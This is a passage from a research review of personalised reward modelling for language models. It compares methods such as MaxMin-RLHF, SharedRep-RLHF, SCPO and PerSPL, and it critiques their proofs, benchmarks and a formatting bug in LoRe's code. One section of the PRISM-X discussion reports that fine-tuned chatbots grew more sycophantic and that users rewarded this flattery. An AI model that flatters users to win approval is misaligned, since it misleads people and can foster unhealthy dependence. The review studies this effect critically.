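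Demographic comparisons can still miss most of the variation between individuals. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the slopes and offsets of PRISM participants' ratings. Only the link between gender and the offset remained after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation. Demographics were more useful for predicting ratings of offensiveness. In Fleisig and colleagues' experiment, adding demographics to the text reduced the error for individual ratings by about 10%, and adding only the survey answers reduced it by the same amount.

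## Does pooling labels help a small group or harm it?

Developers sometimes know which group each labeller belongs to, for example because they asked what country the labeller lives in. They can then fit a separate reward model to each group, so that a large group's labels don't outweigh a small group's. But the small group may have too few labels for an accurate model of its own, and also using other groups' labels might then serve it better.

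### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep the groups separate. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort the labels by group. If the groups are unknown, estimate them by expectation–maximisation, the procedure that EM-DPO also uses.
2. Fit one reward model to each group's labels.
3. Train a single language model for whichever group it currently serves worst, according to the groups' reward models.

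The last step aims to find the language model π that maximises

min over groups u of (average of r_u over π's answers) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r_u is group u's reward, π₀ is the original language model, and β sets the penalty for drifting from it. *MaxMin-RLHF* takes this max-min objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does.

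The objective uses estimated rewards, so it can fail the group it is meant to protect. Suppose a language model can answer in one of three styles, and the small group has so few labels that its reward model is badly wrong:

| Style | Majority's reward | Minority's true reward | Minority's estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Max-min training would choose B based on the true rewards, because the lower of the two groups' rewards for B is 5. It instead chooses C, the worst style for both groups, because the estimates put C's lower reward at 4. Training for the majority alone would have chosen A, which is better for the minority than C.

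The opposite mistake is also possible if the minority's reward model overestimates every style, because the group then looks well served and training ignores it. Comparisons can't rule this out, because they reveal only differences between rewards within a group. In the conference version of their paper on a related method, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) say that assuming linear rewards makes comparisons between groups well defined. But the zero point then depends on the embedding. Adding the same vector to every answer's embedding leaves all predicted choices unchanged, yet can raise one group's average reward and lower another's.

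### Adding a shared layer

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) first repeats an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues in which a language model completes IMDb film reviews. The majority wants positive reviews and the minority wants concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share of the labels fell. It served the two groups almost equally well only when that share reached about 20%.

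SharedRep-RLHF keeps the max-min objective but replaces the separate reward models with a shared representation. Each set of weights describes a whole group instead of one person. In the theory, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in LoRe. In the experiments, the shared part is a linear layer on top of a language model, followed by one output for each group.

This structure doesn't restrict the rewards in the paper's experiments, which have two groups and K of at least 2. One direction can be the majority's separate reward and another the minority's, with each group putting all its weight on its own direction. The shared model can represent any pair of separate models this way, so the best fit to the labels is the same for both methods. Any advantage of the shared model must come from how training reaches that fit or from where it stops. Training runs for only a few passes through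 the data, and each majority label adjusts the layer that the minority's reward also uses. This probably pulls the two rewards towards each other, much as shrinkage does.

### Testing the error bounds

Mukherjee and colleagues compare the methods with two bounds. Leaving out constants and a small penalty term, the error in group u's reward is at most of order

- √((d + ln(1/δ)) / N_u) with separate models
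- √((d + ln(1/δ)) / N) with the shared layer

d is the length of the embedding, N_u is the number of labels from group u, N is the total number of labels, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a group with 1% of the labels, the first expression is ten times the second.

The second bound can't be right as stated. It depends on everyone's labels but not on how many come from the group itself, and the lemma sets no minimum group size. If a group has no labels, its weights don't affect the fit, so the program could put all the weight on length when the group cares only about tone. A million labels from other people wouldn't correct this, but under the bound the error would shrink towards zero. The two-part error formula avoids the problem by including a separate term for the weights, which depends only on the group's own labels.

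Each group has its own error vector, the difference between its estimated and true reward parameters, but the proof sums the errors over all labels and then mistakenly treats the vectors as identical. Without that step, the proof limits only the average of the groups' squared errors, weighted by their numbers of labels. A group with 1% of the labels could have 100 times the average squared error without violating that limit.

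This could affect training as well as the theory. The algorithm guards against overestimated rewards by subtracting a margin for uncertainty, which it calculates from the second bound. The margin is the same for every group, so a group with ten labels gets no more protection than one with ten thousand.

A further theorem says that sharing beats separate models by at least

ρ_min ξ_u − (a term that shrinks as N grows)

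whenever the two methods lead to different language models. ρ_min is the probability of the rarest prompt, which is tiny for ordinary text. ξ_u is a gap between answers' rewards that must exist under every reward model the theory allows. But the theory allows a model that gives every answer a reward of zero, which makes ξ_u zero, so the theorem guarantees no gain.

Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how many labels it takes to identify the worst-served group. When the groups are clearly different, their bound grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the entropy gap between the worst-served group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by 16. A group's entropy here measures how evenly a model trained for that group would spread its answers. The bound relies on a lemma that the worst-served group always has the highest entropy, which isn't true in general. Suppose one group gives two answers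 rewards of 0 and 0, and another gives them −5 and −6. The second group is worse off whichever answer the model gives, but the first has the higher entropy. Similar groups are plausibly harder to rank, but the 1/Δ⁴ rate is unreliable.

### What happened in the experiments

The experiments provide better evidence for sharing than the theory does. Mukherjee and colleagues changed the IMDb task so that both groups valued conciseness. The majority now wanted only concise reviews, while the minority's score was 70% positivity and 30% conciseness. In a second task, based on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to elaborate, step-by-step explanation.

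The table gives the average scores of the trained models' answers, according to each group's true preferences. "Separate" means MaxMin-RLHF and "shared" means SharedRep-RLHF.

| Minority's share of labels | IMDb minority, separate | IMDb minority, shared | IMDb majority, separate | IMDb majority, shared | GSM8K minority, separate | GSM8K minority, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
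| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards gave the minority scores of 0.808 on IMDb and 0.415 on GSM8K. With a 1% minority, sharing closed about 44% of the gap to those scores on IMDb and 40% on GSM8K.

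On IMDb, the majority gained even more. With separate models and a 1% minority, the majority scored only 0.445 despite supplying 99% of the labels, compared with 0.848 when training used the true rewards. A likely explanation is that training optimized a badly estimated minority reward, which hurt the majority, as in the example with three styles. Max-min training is supposed to raise the lower of the two groups' scores, and sharing raised it from 0.445 to 0.687.

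Win rates are less favourable to sharing. They measure how often a model's answer scores higher than that of the model trained on true rewards. On GSM8K with a 5% minority, sharing raised the minority's win rate from 4.9% to 25.3%. On IMDb it raised the minority's win rate at all four minority shares, by 0.8 to 7.5 points, but lowered the majority's at three of them. With a 5% minority, the majority's win rate fell from 34.3% to 15.4%. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a high majority win rate may indicate bias towards the majority. That explanation doesn't fit the table, where separate models gave the majority a lower average score than sharing did.

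#### Why sharing lost at 15% and 20%

On GSM8K, sharing helped the minority at 1%, 5% and 10% but hurt it at 15% and 20%. A natural interpretation is that sharing reduces variance but adds some bias. A small group's separate estimate is noisy, so moving it towards the majority's can reduce the error even though the groups differ. As the group supplies more labels, the noise falls but the bias from sharing remains.

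Suppose the minority's true weight on a single direction differs from the majority's by 1, and each minority label gives a reading of the minority's weight with a noise variance of 4. Using the majority's weight for the minority gives a squared error of 1, however many labels the minority supplies. Averaging the minority's own n readings gives an expected squared error of 4/n. The majority's weight is therefore the better estimate with fewer than four minority labels, equally good with four, and worse with more than four.

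The difference between the tasks fits this interpretation. On GSM8K, the groups agree on correctness but otherwise want nearly opposite things. Sharing should therefore introduce more bias there than on IMDb, where the minority also holds the majority's only preference. Sharing still helped on IMDb at 20%.

This interpretation doesn't explain all the results. With sharing, the GSM8K score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority supplied more labels, although more information should have helped. The separate models did better with 1% of the labels than with 5%. The reported margins of error are no more than 0.004, but they probably reflect variation between test answers rather than between training runs. Repeated runs could move the crossover or remove it.

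#### Groups with a trait in common

The researchers simulated the groups and gave them a shared trait that the method could use. The simulated labels contained no mistakes, because the answer with the higher score always won. For the original IMDb groups, which had nothing in common, the researchers report results only for MaxMin-RLHF. The experiments therefore show that sharing can help when groups partly agree, but not how often real groups agree enough. The researchers also chose K after comparing scores at several values, and MaxMin-RLHF has no such setting to adjust.

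A third experiment is less favourable to sharing. It uses prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a minority that values only helpfulness and a majority that gives 70% of its weight to harmlessness. With a 1% minority, sharing raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority is the worse-served group here, so by this measure sharing harmed the group that the max-min objective is meant to protect. Mukherjee and colleagues say that sharing helped the minority without compromising the majority, citing win rates, which rose by one point for the minority and two for the majority.

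### Using a small group's labels only where they differ

Another way to use other people's labels is to train a model on them first, then use the small group's labels only to correct it. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) do this for PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They start with an existing reward model trained on broad preference data, which they call the global model, and train a copy for each country.

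Their method, SCPO, has two parts. A filter keeps a comparison only if the global model gave the labeller's choice a probability below a threshold, τ. With τ = 0.5, it keeps only the choices that contradict the global model. The program then gives each remaining comparison the weight

min(1, e^((r₊ − r₋)/β))

where r₊ and r₋ are the global model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and β sets how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a choice that the global model scored 1 point below the alternative gets a weight of 0.37, and one that it scored 3 points below gets 0.05. The filter selects disagreements, and the weights then reduce the influence of the largest ones.

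The two global models tested were a small one from OpenAssistant and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The table gives accuracy on people who were not in the training data, averaged across the seven countries. The middle column covers only the choices that contradict the global model.

| Training on a country's labels | OpenAssistant, all choices | OpenAssistant, contradicting choices | Tülu 3, all choices |
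|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition | 62.6% |
| All labels, equal weight | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

The filter alone is harmful, probably because it leaves only training examples that contradict the global model. The easiest way to fit those examples is to reverse the global model's rankings. Reversing Tülu 3's rankings completely would give about 37% accuracy, close to the filtered model's 39%.

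With weights and tuning, the OpenAssistant version beats ordinary training by 1.3 points while using 58% of the labels. In a test against a random selection of the same size with the same weights, the filter reached 63.7% and the random selection 60.3%. So the filter selects more useful comparisons than random selection does, at least for this model. Oh and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have tuned the settings on the test data, which would inflate the results.

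According to its abstract, SCPO is up to 280% more data-efficient than training on all the labels. That figure apparently comes from Tülu 3, for which the filter kept about a third of the labels. With those labels, accuracy was 61.4%, 1.5 points lower than with all the labels and lower than with no training on the country's labels. The abstract also reports gains of up to 7 points. The largest gain in the PRISM results is for Mexico, whose percentages are consistent with a test set of only 122 comparisons. If so, the gain amounts to about eight choices.

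The tuned version doesn't learn much more about a country's distinctive preferences than ordinary training does. It correctly predicts 28.7% of choices that contradict the global model, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training. At its best threshold, 0.7, about 30% of the comparisons it keeps are ones where the global model's prediction weakly matches the labeller's choice.

#### Does the filter select mistakes?

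A choice can contradict the global model because the labeller has a different preference or because the labeller made a mistake. Suppose a country's people truly disagree with the global model on 20% of comparisons, and labellers pick the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. Out of 100 labels:

- 18 contradict the global model because of a genuine difference
- 8 contradict it by mistake
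- 72 agree with it correctly
- 2 agree with it by mistake.

With τ = 0.5, the filter keeps the first two kinds. Mistakes make up 10% of all labels but 31% (8 of 26) of those kept. If only 5% of all labels reflected genuine disagreement, that share would be 68%. The closer a group's preferences are to everyone else's, the larger the share of mistakes among the labels the filter keeps.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements may be labelling errors and argue that larger ones are more likely to be errors. The weights should therefore remove some mistakes, but they also remove strong differences that are genuine. If the global model strongly favours secular answers, the clearest choices of a group that wants quoted scripture would count for almost nothing.

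Some of the paper's examples look more like noise or individual taste than national culture. One Chilean labeller scored two explanations of why not to cheat in exams at 94 and 93, and the method treats this one-point gap as a preference. A South African labeller preferred an answer that stated how many countries use the death penalty over one that avoided giving a number.

The researchers didn't add known mistakes to the labels to see how many the filter would keep. The test against random selection doesn't show whether the method learns anything specific to a country, because the useful labels might correct errors that the global model makes about PRISM participants everywhere. Training on the filtered Canadian labels and testing on Chileans would help answer this.

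## Do the person-specific parts predict real people's choices?

A personalised reward model can beat a pooled one without having learned anything about individuals, for example because its developers tuned it more carefully. To find out whether the personal part works, a researcher can predict the same person's choices in three ways:

- from the person's own reward direction
- from the population's direction, fitted to everyone together
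- from a stranger's direction, fitted to someone else picked at random.

Suppose a pooled model predicts 64% of someone's choices and a personal model predicts 68%. If a stranger's direction also predicts 68%, the improvement doesn't depend on who is choosing. If a stranger's direction predicts only 60%, the personal part does describe this person. A personal part can also describe someone without improving predictions. If the person's own direction predicted 63%, a stranger's 60% and the population's 64%, the labels would have contained some information about the person, but noise in the estimate would have outweighed it.

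The test comparisons must also be new to the model. If pairs from the same Community Alignment pick were in both the training and the test data, a flexible model could memorize which answer won. Eldagla and colleagues therefore held out whole conversation turns.

### Removing the personal terms

In Reward Basis Decomposition, setting every personal deviation to zero after fitting leaves only the population's direction, so the change in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute.

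The person-specific parts made no measurable difference on Community Alignment. The versions with and without personal terms differed by 0.07 percentage points, with a spread of 0.19 points across ranks and random seeds. The paper is inconsistent about which version did better, but the difference is indistinguishable from zero either way. A gain of half a point would probably have been detectable.

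The penalty on personal deviations doesn't explain this result. Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the personal terms never helped. They also didn't help for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs each, or the 37 with at least 250. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own direction was about as accurate as a stranger's.

The researchers then fitted the model to 140 people, froze the shared directions and the population average, and learned only a deviation for each of 60 newcomers. The pretrained reward model predicted 63.8% of the newcomers' choices.

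| Pairs from each newcomer | Population's direction | With a personal deviation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss with five pairs is within its spread, so it may be chance, but all four differences are negative. A personal deviation should have helped on average if people varied as much as the penalty allowed for, so the losses suggest that people differed less than that along these directions. Newcomers still benefited from other people's labels, because the population's direction beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points.

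#### Could the method have found a real difference?

A method that never finds personal preferences would also produce these results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data with known differences between people. They simulated 60 people who each liked some qualities of an answer and disliked others, and had all of them judge the same answers. The simulated people disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split of the data, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each person's own direction predicted 91%. Over four runs, a person's own direction predicted their choices better than a stranger's did, by an average of 40 points.

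They also planted a disagreement in the real PRISM data by dividing the labellers into two groups and altering the embeddings so that the groups' choices pointed in opposite directions. With 15 pairs per person, a person's own direction predicted 54% of choices without the planted disagreement and 88% with it. The population's direction predicted 57% in both cases. PRISM therefore has enough data to reveal some kinds of personal preference.

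But the planted preference was very strong. Its size was half the median length of the difference between two answers' embeddings. If such a difference were equally large in all 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one of them would be 1/64 of its length, so the planted signal was about 32 times as large as that component. The paper reports results for only one other strength, which is eight times larger. The planted preference was also perfectly consistent, unlike people's preferences.

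Both controls also depend on the embedding capturing whatever people disagree about. The simulated people's choices came from the embeddings, and the researchers added the PRISM signal directly to the embeddings. If real people disagree about something that the embedding barely captures, such as humour, neither control would reveal the problem. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences. They used one pretrained reward model, two datasets and one type of model, in which rewards are linear in the embedding. Even in the simulation, their method matched only about half of the people to the right direction.

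### The formatting error in LoRe's code

The same researchers found that LoRe's released code revealed which answer was preferred. It stored the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected answer as a list. The program that assembled the conversation then printed the list literally, with brackets and quotation marks around the text. A model could therefore identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. The held-out data had the same fault, so the test did not reveal the problem.

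On PRISM, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting. The VRF paper reports a similar figure. At 59%, LoRe only matched the pretrained reward model it started from.

The corrected code also discards the 151 of 12,999 turns that had no rejected answer. In a separate error, the code was supposed to load the pretrained model's reward direction as LoRe's reference point, but it loaded a column of numbers from an internal layer instead. This made both the baseline and LoRe's penalty for departing from it wrong.

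According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team told them in private correspondence that the formatting fault had affected the published accuracy figures. LoRe's published gains on this data therefore can't be used as evidence for personalisation, though the method itself could still work.

Testing a stranger's direction on each person's choices would probably have revealed the problem. The same formatting marked everyone's preferred answers, so the stranger's direction would also have scored close to 98%.

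### Asking the same people two years later

Predicting choices is only a means to giving people answers they prefer, and Kirk and colleagues tested that directly in *PRISM-X*. They trained models on the original PRISM data, and the 530 returning labellers, from 52 countries, each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without further training
- the same model after pooled fine-tuning, which applied direct preference optimisation to everyone's PRISM labels
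- the same model after personalised fine-tuning with P-RLHF, using the embedding it had learned for that participant
- a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants held four sets of conversations: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. They first picked the best of four answers to an opening prompt. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and ranked and rated them.

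| Measure | Personalised fine-tuning | Pooled fine-tuning | Original model | Description in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked after the first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being ranked first after talking, relative to the original | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to the original | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Hypothetical weekly payment, relative to the original | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

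Pooled fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalisation adds the remaining 1.5 points, which are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The differences between the pooled and personalised models in first picks and payments narrowly miss significance after correction, and the difference in final rankings isn't significant. Participants picked the personalised model's first answer over the pooled model's about 53% of the time.

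Even this small advantage may not come from personalization, because P-RLHF also trains a generic embedding, which pooled fine-tuning lacks. Kirk and colleagues didn't show participants answers generated with a stranger's embedding, so they couldn't separate the effect of the training procedure from the effect of using the participant's own embedding.

The advantage may have been so small because the pooled model learned to adapt to the prompt. People who ask about religion may want a different kind of answer from people who ask about programming, so the prompt already contains some information about the person. Kirk and colleagues also suggest this explanation. Changing tastes are unlikely to be the reason, because when participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

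#### Longer and more flattering answers

Much of the gain from fine-tuning came from traits that participants liked on average. The two fine-tuned models' first answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the model with a description in its prompt. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. The model with the description did poorly largely because its answers were shorter. After adjustment for length, the personalised model kept a significant lead over the original, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

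GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, also scored the conversations for several traits on scales from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend. They also gave more specific answers. With length and the other traits held constant, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy and 4.88 points higher for each additional point of specificity.

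If most people like flattery, a pooled model can learn this preference as easily as a personalised model can. This may be another reason the two models did almost equally well. Higher ratings also don't necessarily show that people are better off, because people may prefer a flattering answer at the time without benefiting from it. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on short-term judgements could encourage dependence on chatbots, although their experiment didn't measure long-term effects.

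### Simulated and real labellers

Many methods have done well on simulated labellers, so it matters how closely a simulation can match a particular person. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the person's demographics and written statements about their values and preferences. GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

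GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model participants ranked first was also the one they rated highest in only 68.8% of trials, so that figure is a more realistic ceiling for GPT-4o's accuracy than 100%.

The simulation was better at predicting averages. Both versions ranked the fine-tuned models first and the model with a description in its prompt last. But the version in which GPT-4o read the real conversations reversed the order of the personalised and pooled models. The true difference between those two was small, but a developer relying on that version would have answered this section's question wrongly.

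The simulated people also behaved differently from the real ones:

- When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position 7.2%. Human choices ranged from 23.2% to 28.6% across positions.
- GPT-4o tended to discuss general policy questions such as universal basic income. Only real people raised subjects such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.
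- Simulated people resembled one another much more than real people did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing.
- Real people scored 1.2 out of 10 for sycophancy towards the chatbot, and simulated people scored 3.4.

The last difference changed how the chatbots behaved. In human conversations, flattery from either side predicted more flattery from the other at the next turn. But when a simulated person became more flattering, the chatbot became less so. A test with simulated people may therefore miss mutual flattery that builds up with real ones.

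GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple form of role-play, so newer simulators may do better. The simulated labellers in PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 are weighted sums of a few scores, which is close to how shared-representation methods model people. High accuracy on them therefore shows that a method can recover this structure when it exists, but not that real people's preferences have it.

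### The positive results from PerSPL

The strongest recent evidence in favour of personal models comes from *PerSPL*, in which Xu and colleagues supplement each person's labels with answers that nobody has labelled. The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a personalised reward model on the labelled comparisons. A penalty of ((r₊ + r₋)/2)² keeps the average of each pair's two scores near zero, where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers.
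2. For each person, estimate how likely an answer with a given score is to be one the person would choose. Use this to mark unlabelled answers as liked or disliked, and discard the uncertain ones.
3. Train a new model on the real labels and the invented ones.

The penalty is needed because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both pairs are ordered correctly, but the answer rejected on the first prompt outscores the one chosen on the second. After centring, both pairs score 0.5 and −0.5, so a single threshold can separate liked answers from disliked ones.

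Xu and colleagues tested the method on 40 labellers from Reddit TL;DR and 38 from Chatbot Arena. Half of each group provided training labels, and the other half were treated as new people. The table shows accuracy with 100 labels from each training person and 50 from each new person on TL;DR, and with 25 and 12 on Chatbot Arena.

| Reward model | TL;DR, training people | TL;DR, new people | Arena, training people | Arena, new people |
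|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unchanged | 64.5% | 64.6% | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| Pooled | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| VPL (small language model) | 57.0% | 56.9% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| PAL (small language model) | 56.9% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 68.4% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| MRM | 70.0% | 69.8% | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL, real labels only | 69.5% | 69.7% | – | – |
| PerSPL | 70.7% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

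VPL and PAL can't be compared fairly with the other methods because they used the small language models in their released code, GPT-2 and OPT-350M, while the others used an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Their low scores may have little to do with how they represent people.

PerSPL scores 7.5 points higher than the pooled model for the TL;DR training people, but training settings seem to matter almost as much as personalisation. Without the invented labels and the centring penalty, PerSPL has the same form as LoRe and uses the same embeddings and labels, yet this version still scores 4.2 points higher than LoRe for these people. The pooled model scored below the unchanged pretrained model and varied by 4.8 points between runs, so it may also have been poorly tuned. Better tuning might close much of the 7.5-point gap.

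The unlabelled answers contribute less. Adding them with centring raised accuracy on TL;DR by 1.2 points for people in the training data and 0.4 points for new people. Without centring, adding them lowered accuracy for people in the training data by 5.8 points.

On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL beats the next best method by 2.2 points overall, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.2. The test set has only 571 comparisons, so the lead amounts to about 13 choices. The interval measures variation between five random divisions of the same 38 people, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with other people. The unchanged pretrained model scored 3.4 points higher on the training people than on the new ones. It had learned nothing about either group, so this difference came from who happened to be in each half, and it is larger than the gap between the two best methods.

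Three personalised methods beat the pooled model on TL;DR, which is some evidence that these labellers have predictable individual tastes. However, Xu and colleagues didn't report how well another person's weights would have predicted each labeller's choices, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from fitting individual tastes.

### A benchmark of model-written preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers constructed to be easy to tell apart with enough knowledge of the person. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different person, along with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that satisfied the list and one designed to avoid it. A reward model succeeds if it scores the first answer higher.

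Given the list, Gemini-3-Flash picked the right answer 98% to 99% of the time. Without any information about the person, it scored 72% to 76%, depending on the subject, and was still the best of the models tested. Ma and colleagues conclude that existing reward models struggle with personal preferences.

The test doesn't isolate personal preference as cleanly as the researchers suggest. Human annotators gave the intended answers average helpfulness scores of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, and the other answers 4.30 to 4.55. Nearly everyone would therefore share part of the preference for the intended answers, which helps explain how a model can get three quarters of the pairs right without information about who asked. The researchers acknowledge that some personal requests also match ordinary ideas of a good answer.

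They also trained several reward models on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a text description of the person. The table shows each model's average accuracy across the benchmark's three subjects.

| Method | 3-billion model, no description | 3-billion model, with description | 8-billion model, no description | 8-billion model, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
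| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

An ordinary reward model without a description was the most accurate in this table. Descriptions helped every method with the larger model but only GPO and VPL with the smaller one. The choice of underlying language model affected accuracy more than whether the method was personalized. The table shows adapted versions of GPO, VPL and PAL because the benchmark has only one question per person, so it lacks the earlier choices these methods usually use.

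The rank correlation between six reward models' benchmark scores and their usefulness for producing answers was 0.26 when the models selected the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when researchers used them for training. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because with only six models it would have to be about 0.89. Ma and colleagues nevertheless say that benchmark scores faithfully predict how useful a reward model will be for producing answers.

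The benchmark contains no choices by the people whose preferences it describes. It shows that a capable model can apply a person's wishes once someone has written them down. A shared preference model has the harder task of inferring those wishes from a few choices.

### Why the measured gains are small

On Community Alignment, even people with at least 250 pairs didn't benefit, so a shortage of labels per person can't fully explain the null result. On TL;DR, increasing the labels per training person from 100 to 150 raised PerSPL's accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.9%.

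There may still have been too few people to learn the directions along which they disagree. For Eldagla and colleagues' roughly 27,000 training pairs, the simple formula gives a shared error of about 4,096 / 27,000 = 0.15 for one direction, or 0.46 if each pick counts once. Noise could hide disagreements smaller than this, however many labels each person gave. The formula probably overstates the error, though, especially since the penalties restrict the fit.

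In PRISM, the candidate answers could be too alike for people's choices to show their preferences. That explanation is weaker for Community Alignment, whose developers deliberately varied the answers, although those answers may still not reflect rarer preferences.

Several results suggest that individual differences really are small in everyday comparisons. When Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment labellers into two halves, one half's population direction predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction. In PRISM-X, pooled fine-tuning provided most of the improvement even though participants came from 52 countries.

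About a third of choices remain unexplained, and nobody has measured how much of this is noise. The inconsistency between people's rankings and ratings in PRISM-X suggests that the noise is substantial. The rest could include stable personal preferences that the model cannot represent.

The embedding is one likely reason it couldn't express them. A reward model trained on pooled choices learns to score qualities that most people like, and may discard details that only some people care about. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) give indirect support for this in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They generated many answers for each person and selected the one that best matched a text the person had actually written. The best match kept improving as the pool of answers grew, but selecting answers with general reward models achieved only a small part of that improvement. A much smaller network did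 better on all nine datasets by using the internal states of the model that generated the answers.

Part of that gap is automatic, because adding to a pool can't make its best match worse. Also, the target was word overlap with the person's own writing rather than a choice between two answers. Poor features can't easily explain why personalisation added little in PRISM-X, because training there adjusted the whole language model.

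Most people's choices in these datasets probably depend mainly on shared preferences, though weak features and too few people may hide some person-specific ones. This conclusion is based on averages, which could easily miss a preference that matters to only four people in a thousand. Predicting those people's choices perfectly would raise average accuracy by only about as much as the spread in the Community Alignment result, and a random sample of 200 people would include, on average, fewer than one of them.

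## Whose preferences should count, and how much, in the finished system?

Even if a developer knew everyone's preferences exactly, the system would need a rule for handling disagreements. Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the people a system will serve. The developer has 800 labels from 40 people in the first group, 150 labels from 15 people in the second and 50 labels from 10 people in the third. Each group's influence depends on whether the developer counts labels, labelers or people served.

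| What counts equally | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each label | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Each labeller | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Each member of the population | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Ordinary training gives each label equal weight, so the third group makes up a fifth of the population but has only a twentieth of the influence. A developer could also weight people by need, giving more influence to those the system currently serves worst. The max-min objective is the extreme case, optimizing only for the worst-served group.

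Giving every label equal weight favours people who have time to label more. If every labeller has equal weight instead, the result still favours the people the recruiter happened to reach. Weighting groups by their share of the population avoids both problems, but someone has to decide whether the population is a country's residents, the system's current users or everyone its answers affect.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

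To match the population shares, the developer multiplies each label's training loss by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the labels. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, 0.3/0.15 = 2 and 0.2/0.05 = 4. The groups' weighted totals are then 500, 300 and 200.

The correction makes estimates noisier. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise average:

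(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 150 × 2² + 50 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 1,712.5 ≈ 584

The third group supplies 5% of the labels but 47% of the variance in the weighted average, if all labels are equally noisy. Capping every weight at 2 would raise the effective sample size to about 728 but leave this group with only 11% of the influence.

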